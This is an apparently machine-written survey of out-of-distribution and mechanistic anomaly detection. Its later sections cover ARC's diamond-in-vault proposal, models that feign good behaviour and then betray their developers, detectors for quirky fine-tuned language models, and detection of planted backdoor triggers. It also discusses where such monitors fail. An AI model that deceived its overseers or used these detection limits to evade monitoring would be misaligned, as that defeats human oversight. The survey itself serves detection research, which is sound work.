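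The choice of model and autoencoder limits which differences the method can name. Jiang and colleagues added a few Croatian texts full of emojis to a large collection, and found the link between Croatian and emojis using latents from Llama 3.3 70B. They missed it with a 16,000-latent autoencoder trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, probably because none of its labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. The Llama autoencoder also has labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents, and Goodfire removed many latents related to harmful content, which is a serious limitation for anyone checking data for harmful material.

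Comparing so many latents also produces gaps by chance. With 1,000 independent documents in each set, a latent that fires on half of them needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to pass a Bonferroni correction for 61,521 tests, and a latent that fires on 5% needs about 5 points. The 3-point cutoff in step 4 is well below both.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries rather than the chance of making any. For each latent, the method creates an artificial copy that has no connection to the property being studied, and it keeps the latent only if it clearly outperforms the copy. With a limit of 10%, the method identified 129 of 512 latents as relevant to whether a text was positive or negative, and up to about 13 of those would be expected to be false. The guarantee relies on approximating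 the latents with a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly because latents are usually zero.

The check in step 6 catches wrong labels but not chance differences, because Jiang and colleagues check the same documents that suggested the hypothesis. If one set contains more sarcastic replies by chance, a careful reader will still find more sarcasm in it. Chance can't explain Grok-4's 46-point gap, but it could explain some of the gaps just above the 1-point threshold, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.2-point lead over Grok-4 in sarcastic agreement.

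Checking hypotheses on new documents solves this problem. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of job advertisements, generates hypotheses from one group of companies and tests them on advertisements from others, after removing text that appears in both. A second language model checks the hypotheses and must support its verdicts with quotations, so a person can compare the claimed differences with the original wording.

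## Scoring a single input by how unusual its features are

Comparing data sets requires a batch of new inputs, so a hospital that wants a warning about one odd X-ray needs an anomaly score instead, a single number that measures how unusual that image's features are. Most such scores are based on how far the features lie from those of the training data, so they don't require examples of anomalies.

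### Distance to the nearest class mean

Much later work starts from a score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed. They run the training data through a finished classifier and compute the mean μ_c of the features of each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how features vary around their class means. For a new input with features h(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

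d_c² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The anomaly score is the smallest of these distances. A common threshold is the one that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by the normal variation in that direction. Suppose there is one class with mean (0, 0) and two independent features with variances 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations 2 and 0.5). The point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/2 = 1.5 from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5/0.5 = 3. Their Euclidean distances are in the reverse order, 3 and 1.5. If both features follow a bell curve, 32% of familiar inputs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (3, 0), but only 1% have a larger one than (0, 1.5).

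The distance is a natural measure if the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that such features would give exactly the softmax formula that classifiers already use. But a softmax classifier can also work on features with other distributions, so using one doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be. As evidence, they found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the classifier.

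They tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the distance wrongly accepted 45.5% of the house numbers, compared with 67.5% for the classifier's highest probability. Papers in this field usually report this error as the false positive rate, because they count familiar images as the positives. Combining the distances from several layers and slightly changing each image in the direction that lowers its distance, which lowers it more for familiar images, cut the rate to 3.6%. Later researchers mostly went back to the penultimate layer alone.

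### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class mean can be a poor summary of a class. If a feature is always close to −1 or +1, as in the MMD example, an input with the value 0 can have a Mahalanobis distance of 0 even though no training image has a value near 0.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by measuring the distance to individual training examples. They scale every feature vector to length one, z = h/‖h‖, and use the score

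r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest training example. They used k = 50 on CIFAR-10 and k = 200 on CIFAR-100. With k above 1, one stray training image can't make an anomaly look normal. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the feature distribution, and a statistical test on the classes' features had rejected the Gaussian assumption. It has to store the features of all training images, but search software can find neighbours among billions of vectors in milliseconds.

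On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 29.2% of unfamiliar images across five datasets, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but more photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

### Correcting for feature length

The Mahalanobis distance also works much better on some networks than on others of similar quality. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two image classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs checked by hand to make sure they show no ImageNet class. The distance missed 58.2% of these photographs with a SwinV2 network and 31.3% with a vision transformer that was less accurate on ImageNet.

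They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length. The lengths in the SwinV2 network varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why the distance fails on these easy cases.

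Suppose the nearest class mean is (2, 0), and the shared standard deviation is 2 in both directions because other classes have long vectors. An unfamiliar image's feature vector (1, 1) points 45 degrees away from the class mean, but its distance is only √(1 + 1)/2, or about 0.7. The feature vector (10, 10) points in the same direction as (1, 1) and has a distance of about 6.4.

Müller and Hein correct the distance by scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the means, covariance and distance. Both images then become (0.71, 0.71) and get the same score. On NINCO, this cut the SwinV2 network's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also ran 17 tests with artificial noise images and counted a miss rate of 10% or more as a failure. For three networks, the original distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests, and the corrected distance failed none.

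### Correcting the whole activation profile

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) also removes differences in length, but by replacing the activations. The method sorts the activations of each familiar image and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile. It then replaces a new input's largest activation with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second largest value, and so on. With the profile (6, 3, 1), the activations (1, 9, 4) become (1, 6, 3). The result keeps the ranking of the units and discards the sizes of their activations, the opposite of what the sorted lists in topological uncertainty do.

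To get a score after this step, Guglielmo and Masana pass the new activations to the classification layer and usually compute the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all classes, which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the step raised the AUROC by about 2.5 points. It narrowed the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images from 5.5 to 3.6, but it also reduced the standard deviation of the familiar scores from 4.6 to 2.0, so the two groups overlapped less.

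The ranked shift also helps when applied before computing a Mahalanobis distance. On a CIFAR-100 network, the average miss rate was 79.5% for the plain distance, 72.9% with length normalisation and 50.0% with the ranked shift. On three ImageNet networks, the ranked shift was only 1 to 3 points better than normalisation.

The performance of other methods that edit activations depends more on the network than that of the ranked shift. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best of them missed 34.0% of unfamiliar images, while the ranked shift missed 40.9%. With a vision transformer, the same method missed 89.5% and the ranked shift missed 55.2%. That method multiplies the activations by a factor based on a ratio of their sums, which isn't meaningful when activations can be negative, as they can in many newer networks.

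### Anomalies close to the training data

Distance-based scores detect "far" anomalies, such as a texture shown to an animal classifier, more easily than "near" ones, such as an unknown species. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute part of this difficulty to extreme training examples, which can lie closer to near anomalies than to most familiar images. They limit each feature of the stored training examples to a range around its mean that covers a chosen share of the training images. If the mean is 1 and the range extends 2 on either side, a value of 9 becomes 3. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this cut the nearest-neighbour score's miss rate by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

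The line between near and far is itself loose. Liu and colleagues count iNaturalist as near, while Guglielmo and Masana list it as far.

### Current results on ImageNet

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of unfamiliar images from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark suite. The table gives the average miss rate in percent for all 44 classifiers and for four individual networks. ViM combines the classifier's logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

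| Score | All 44 | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B (AugReg) | EVA-02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 27.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 67.8 | 40.0 | 54.3 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 49.5 | 41.6 | 25.7 | 19.7 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 53.1 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 18.0 |
| Mahalanobis, length one | 34.9 | 52.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.7 |

The normalised distance was best on average and improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with the AugReg recipe, and their feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian assumption implies. The nearest-neighbour score did worse on average than the plain Mahalanobis distance, so its 2022 lead on the small CIFAR-10 network did not carry over to these larger networks.

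The choice of network matters more than the choice of score. Of the 44 networks, the most accurate classifier had the lowest miss rate, but it still accepted 17.7% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar ones.

General pretrained features can also help find defects in manufactured parts, but mean pooling dilutes a local signal in an image as it does in a text. If a scratch shifts one unit by 5 standard deviations at one of 49 positions, the average moves by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than it typically varies by chance even if the positions are independent. The detector should therefore score each position separately and keep the highest score. Even then, the features may not suit the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, caution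 that CLIP may represent industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part, less faithfully than ordinary objects.

### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. Their argument against feature distances has five steps:

1. Training a classifier rewards features that separate its own classes and no others.
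2. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one, and no score computed from the features can then tell them apart.
3. Where the features do differ, they differ mainly in a few directions, and these directions depend on the kind of unfamiliar input.
4. Familiar data alone do not reveal those directions, so a detector has to fall back on a general distance that also counts irrelevant ones.
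5. The distance therefore measures whether an input's features are atypical, which is a different question from whether the input comes from another distribution.

The features of a new class can coincide with those of a class the network was trained on. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. But its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This is a deliberately hard case, because cats look more like dogs than most objects do.

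They also estimated how common the problem is in larger networks. For each of four ImageNet classifiers, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has that information, so they treat the oracle's error as unavoidable for any feature-based score. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. This is only an estimate, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

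A second experiment tested whether irrelevant directions make detection worse. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features together, kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers the distance performed almost as well as the oracle. But the choice of directions did not transfer between datasets. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

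The two-feature example shows why no single distance suits every anomaly. With variances 4 and 0.25, 32% of familiar inputs lie further out than (3, 0) by Mahalanobis distance, but only 14% do by ordinary distance. For (0, 1.5), the shares are 1% and 48%. Ordinary distance is therefore better for detecting anomalies in the first direction and Mahalanobis distance is much better for those in the second, but we can't tell from the familiar data which kind will occur.

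Li and colleagues saw the first case in a ResNet-50. They gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the model described ImageNet features less and less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar effect with different features and offered an explanation. If anomalies differ from familiar inputs mostly in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot, the Mahalanobis distance shrinks those differences.

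A perfect model of the familiar data would not remove the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that models the familiar curve exactly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the centre of that curve far to the left treats larger values as more unusual. Its AUROC is higher, about 0.92, only because the misplaced centre happens to be on the opposite side from the anomalies.

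Scores based on the classifier's confidence have similar problems. The classifier may have low confidence on an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues restricted the familiar set to such photographs, these scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 against ImageNet-OOD.

The argument shows that no score built from familiar data alone can be reliable against every kind of anomaly. Such scores can still be useful because inputs from a different source often have atypical features, which is why the better networks in the table catch most of the unfamiliar images.

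### Pretraining on more classes

One reply to the claim that training rewards only features that separate the final classes is that modern classifiers rarely learn from those classes alone. Many first train on a much broader collection. Müller and Hein's results include ten architectures both with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The normalised distance had a lower miss rate with the broader training in all ten, by 4 to 20 points and by 15 on average.

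Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, but find that both kinds of error remain. The largest network they tested, a vision transformer trained without labels on internet images, still had more than 5 points of error on ImageNet-OOD that the oracle could not remove. The best score also performed well below the oracle, and choosing the right directions recovered much of the difference. Pretraining therefore adds useful features but does not identify which ones will matter.

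Part of the gain may also come from pretraining on the anomalies themselves. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues found that detection on it improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet hardly changed. This result gives little evidence about how the networks would handle anomalies absent from the pretraining data.

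### Training with known anomalies

The argument also assumes that the detector has only familiar data. Outlier exposure drops this assumption by adding unfamiliar images to the classifier's training, with the loss

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over familiar images + α · average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The first term trains the network to predict the correct labels. The second trains it to give every class the same probability on outliers, so that low confidence indicates an anomaly.

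Li and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with outliers from other ImageNet classes and α = 0.5. Detection improved on most collections with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network's classification accuracy also fell by more than 10% on altered or newly collected pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained to give uncertain predictions on unusual images will give them on unusual pictures of its training classes as well.

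Adding a separate "unseen" class has the same weakness. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class, put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Known anomalies help if later ones resemble them. That is more plausible for a factory with a few recurring defects than for a self-driving car, which Li and colleagues give as an example where the anomalies differ each time.

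### Errors in the benchmarks

Test data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran studied a detector for scanned documents that masks some of a network's attention heads and records how the network's internal representation changes. On a benchmark that treated memos as the unfamiliar class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326. Guessing would score about 0.5, so a result this low suggests that something is reversed.

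The network had been trained on memos, and the reference data that defined normal for the detector also included them. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. Balachandran then removed memos from both datasets, retrained the network, and tested on memos again.

| Detector | Memos in the training data (AUROC) | Memos removed (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
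| Attention-masking detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The last row suggests a warning sign for this mistake: a near-perfect labelled classifier alongside a detector close to or below chance. The classifier does well because a class that the network has trained on is easy to separate with labels. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs of image collections and found it only once, when a CIFAR-100 classifier received CIFAR-10 images. That pair doesn't contain the mistake, but it is hard because CIFAR-10's broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's finer ones.

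This reply doesn't refute any step of Li and colleagues' argument and affects only how to read low scores. Their dog experiment is also free of the error, because the network never saw a dog in training. Balachandran's corrected results also support their argument. In tests without the error, the labelled classifier usually still beat the best detector on near anomalies, in most cases by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. In the hardest case, with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the unfamiliar class, the labelled classifier reached 0.882 and the best detector 0.595.

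Other benchmarks have the opposite fault, because their supposedly unfamiliar images include familiar objects. Earlier work that Balachandran cites found such objects in more than half the images in some widely used collections for ImageNet. When a detector accepts one of these images as familiar, the benchmark counts this as a miss. NINCO avoids this fault, but the normalised distance still had a miss rate of 18.4% on it with the best network.

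### Which score suits which network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks that differed in architecture, training method and training data. They used CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet as familiar data. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the familiar images in CLIP's feature space, then used statistical tests to find the group of best-performing scores in each setting.

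For a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on the logits, such as the energy score, did best on near anomalies. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the cosine between an input's features and a class mean, did best on more distant ones. For vision transformers pretrained and then fine-tuned, the best scores mostly measured how badly the main directions of the training features reconstruct the input's features. The broad patterns for the convolutional network held across three training methods, though the best individual scores changed.

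Normalising the length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformers, but the normalised score rarely reached the best group. In a separate analysis of ImageNet networks, the normalised score was the best in 34% of cases, more often than any other score. Müller and Hein's ranking therefore holds for large ImageNet classifiers but not for small ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different recipes. No detector was best for all of the networks.

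It may be possible to predict which scores will work best for a given network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far each network had gone towards neural collapse, using only its training data, and trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of good scores from eight such measurements. They fitted the model on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. Compared with always using the best fixed score, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist, because it counts only the best of the roughly eight scores on it. Random lists of the same length did worse on these networks, but about as well on 47 ImageNet networks. So far, the prediction works only between closely related networks.

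## Detecting that a model reached its answer in an unusual way

The distance scores in the last section measure how unusual an input's features are. Even a good score may miss a case where the model gives an ordinary answer to an ordinary input but computes that answer in a way it has not used before.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of ARC described the problem in 2022 with a thought experiment. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The predicted images can be identical, so the output alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

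A mechanistic anomaly is an output that comes from a different internal process than normal outputs do. Christiano's plan for detecting one is to find the normal reason for a model's prediction, using only cases without tampering, and then check whether that reason also applies to a new case. For example, a diamond on video normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture still does not change, but the cause is the thief's skill at copying.

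The number f(x) describes the model's output on input x, such as the predicted chance that the cameras will show a diamond. E[f] is its average over a trusted set of inputs, on which the model behaves normally. For a new input x′, we want to know how much of the difference f(x′) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

An unusual input need not cause a mechanistic anomaly. If emergency lights turn the vault red for the first time, the pictures look unlike any in the trusted set, but the model still predicts a diamond because a diamond is there. An ordinary input can also cause an anomaly. Suppose someone asks a language model whether at least one of two statements is true, and in every trusted case it said yes because it judged the first statement true. On a new and equally ordinary pair, it says yes because it judges the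 second true. This anomaly is harmless, so a person still has to decide whether a detected anomaly matters.

### What the plan assumes

The plan requires normal outputs to share an explanation that someone can find. Nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough for a program to check one against a network, which is probably the most basic objection to the plan. Christiano acknowledged this and added that, even with a definition, there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

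A real network probably has many reasons for each behaviour, so Christiano suggests a cautious rule for mixtures. Suppose the diamond appears for reason A in 60% of trusted cases, for reason B in 39% and for reason C in 1%. The developer does not know which reasons are bad, but is confident that they account for at most 2% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 98% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. A and B qualify, as do all three. A new prediction passes only if every qualifying set covers it, so one based on A or B passes and one based on C does not.

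C may be harmless, though. In Christiano's extreme example, a behaviour has a billion equally common reasons and the tolerance is one in a billion, so the rule flags every case.

The plan also requires that bad outputs come from a different mechanism, which a detector can distinguish in a reasonable amount of time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a possible counterexample from number theory. Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n and checks that the remainder is a. Every prime passes. With n = 15 and a = 2 the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a, because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each factor) all divide 560. Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons, and the test doesn't show which reason applied. Similarly, a model might predict smiling faces on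 camera without containing any trace of whether the people are happy or the cameras have been hacked.

Better primality tests separate the two, so this is not a true counterexample, and ARC knew of none. But mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s, and ARC saw no obvious way to derive one automatically from Fermat's. The post gives a "maybe" 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out camera tampering. If they are not, interpretability research would face the same limit, since understanding the mechanisms would not yield an efficient test where none exists.

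Christiano hoped that if a model only pretended to behave well, its eventual betrayal would count as an anomaly. In training, the model would always choose to answer honestly, so its answers would vary with its beliefs about the world. When it betrayed its developers, its answers would vary with its strategy instead. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose criticisms ARC recommends, doubts this because the model might betray its developers for the same reason it had always behaved well, which was to gain power in the long term. It may also have committed small, unnoticed sabotage in training, in which case the trusted set already contains the bad mechanism.

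The normal explanation must also cover harmless new situations, or the detector will raise constant false alarms. Christiano recognised this problem. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies and an AI guarding a diamond then foils a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason not found in that set. The detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

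One possible fix is to add a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. Both readings trace back to the diamond being in place when nobody tries to steal it or when the AI stops a thief, but not when a thief fakes both sensors.

Matolcsi doubts that any such boundary will hold in practice, and expects false alarms whenever a thief uses an unfamiliar type of drill. Colleagues at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. Matolcsi also describes a later proposal to work out what the sensors would show if the AI had carried out only some of its actions. Half-finished tampering leaves one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. After half of an honest defence, the diamond is either safe or gone, and the cameras agree. But if the thief also attacks the cameras, half of an honest defence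 leaves them in disagreement as well, and the method would flag an AI that did its job. ARC has no solution to this yet.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". It adds that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though some colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* still describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect misalignment.

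### Quirky language models

Other researchers have worked on the problem without a definition. Erik Jenner and colleagues describe the practical version of the task. The developer has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may see the untrusted inputs in advance, but not labels marking the anomalous ones, because labels would make this ordinary classification.

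*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) builds such a task by fine-tuning two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of questions that mention a character. When the character is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly, and when it is Bob, the model learns to use a fixed rule that is only sometimes right. The detector is given only examples with Alice and has to flag when the model is using Bob's rule.

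EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, had earlier reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on a version with just the names Alice and Bob. A detector could do well on that version just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. The new version has 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contains the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each type, so the detector is tested on both new names and harder questions. This lowered the scores on most of the question sets, and by a lot on some.

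Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of features:

- activations from different layers, and the latents that a sparse autoencoder computes from them;
- attribution features, which estimate how much the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" would change if one replaced an attention head's output with its average;
- probe-shift features, which estimate how much the same replacement would hurt a probe that predicts the model's answers.

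They scored the features mainly by their Mahalanobis distance from the average on trusted inputs and by the local outlier factor, which measures how much sparser the data is around a point than around its neighbours. They also counted how many latents fired that had never fired on trusted inputs.

For each set of questions, the table gives the average AUROC of the detectors that score one input at a time and the AUROC of the best of those detectors.

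| Questions | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
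| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and inconsistent elsewhere. Llama's poor results on hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions don't show that the detectors failed, because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on those tasks. It did learn to on city populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still at chance. The science questions were a misleading test anyway, since over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". The "best" columns overstate performance, because nobody could have known in advance which detector to pick.

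No detector worked across all models and tasks. Attribution features scored much higher than activations on Mistral's sentence pairs (0.957 against 0.513, both with the local outlier factor) but much lower on sentiment (0.432 against 0.658). Averaged over all tasks, attribution features scored about the same as activations on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and lower on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). EleutherAI also tried combining the two and found no significant gain.

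Changing the scoring rule made even less difference. The Mahalanobis and local outlier scores on Mistral's activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. On Llama, the count of new latents had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance and a slightly lower average AUROC (0.737 against 0.741), so sparse latents did not help here, although they are easier to name.

Some questions have the same answer under Alice's method and Bob's, so the output does not show which method the model used. Detection worked about as well on these questions as on the others. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.828 where the two methods agree and 0.790 where they disagree. A detector that responds to how the model produced its answer should give this result. But the model's activations must also encode which type of name is in the prompt, and a detector that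 responded only to that would score just as well, so the experiments do not show whether the detectors respond to Bob's rule itself.

### Batches, and the distance between two averages

Detectors that used the whole unlabelled test set did better than those that scored one input at a time. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, the best batch score averaged 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best single-input score. The batch score rescales the test activations using the transformation that makes the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. An input scores high if it lies far from the trusted average, especially along that direction.

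EleutherAI points out that this should help when all anomalies come from one unusual mode of operation, as they do with Bob. If each anomaly were of a different type, they would not share a common direction. Bob's answers were also common in the test set, and a rare anomaly would contribute much less to the variance. On Llama, the advantage was smaller, at 0.79 against 0.76.

A second report from EleutherAI looked into the drop from Mistral to Llama. For each layer, the researchers computed

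S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups of names. If the averages are 2 apart and the variances of all the units add up to 400, S is 0.01. With the Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues found no good detector where S was below 0.01 and few bad ones where it was above 0.1, apart from the science questions. Llama's averages were closer together than Mistral's.

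This explains the failures well but does not help avoid them, because computing S requires known examples of Bob. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs and found only weak correlations. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but its quirky behaviour on city populations and sentiment was still unmistakable. EleutherAI concluded that a model can acquire practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, which is worrying, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

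### Shaking the weights

One diagnosis of these results is that activations are the wrong place to look. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders identify active latents, whereas a mechanism is something that the network's weights implement. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave activations out altogether. They change the weights slightly and watch how the model's loss responds:

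1. Draw many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, using a random search that stays close to the original and keeps the loss on the trusted examples low.
2. Record the loss on every trusted example under each version.
3. Do the same for the new input. Its correct label is unknown, so use the answer the original model gave.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average signals an anomaly.

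Suppose a trusted picture of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 under four versions of a model's weights. If a new picture of an aeroplane has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 0.99. This is presumably because the model recognises both aeroplanes by their wings, so damage to whatever detects wings raises the loss on both pictures. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a hidden checkerboard pattern might have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted picture's losses.

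A hidden pattern of this type is a backdoor. Someone plants it by adding training examples in which the pattern, called the trigger, always comes with the attacker's chosen answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that such a mechanism must sit in "flat" directions of the weights, along which the loss on normal data barely changes, or it would damage normal performance and give itself away. Normal predictions depend mostly on the "sharp" directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is

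∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings of the random search. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the product is zero.

In a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H exactly, 208 directions held 90% of the squared length of clean images' gradients, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks. The argument also covers only mechanisms separate from the normal ones. It gives no reason to expect a low correlation from a model that, as in Matolcsi's objection, betrays its developers using the same mechanisms that made it helpful.

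### Results on planted backdoors

For image classifiers, the test was a standard benchmark with seven types of backdoor and four image collections, and attackers had altered 5% of the training images. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(drop in the attack's success rate − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

On the rating used to compare defences, one that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and normal accuracy from 90% to 85% scores 0.95, while doing nothing scores 0.5. Among versions of the new method that handle images one at a time, the best averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. The rating is not an AUROC, and it overstates the performance of every method that needs a threshold, because the researchers set each threshold where the rating was highest.

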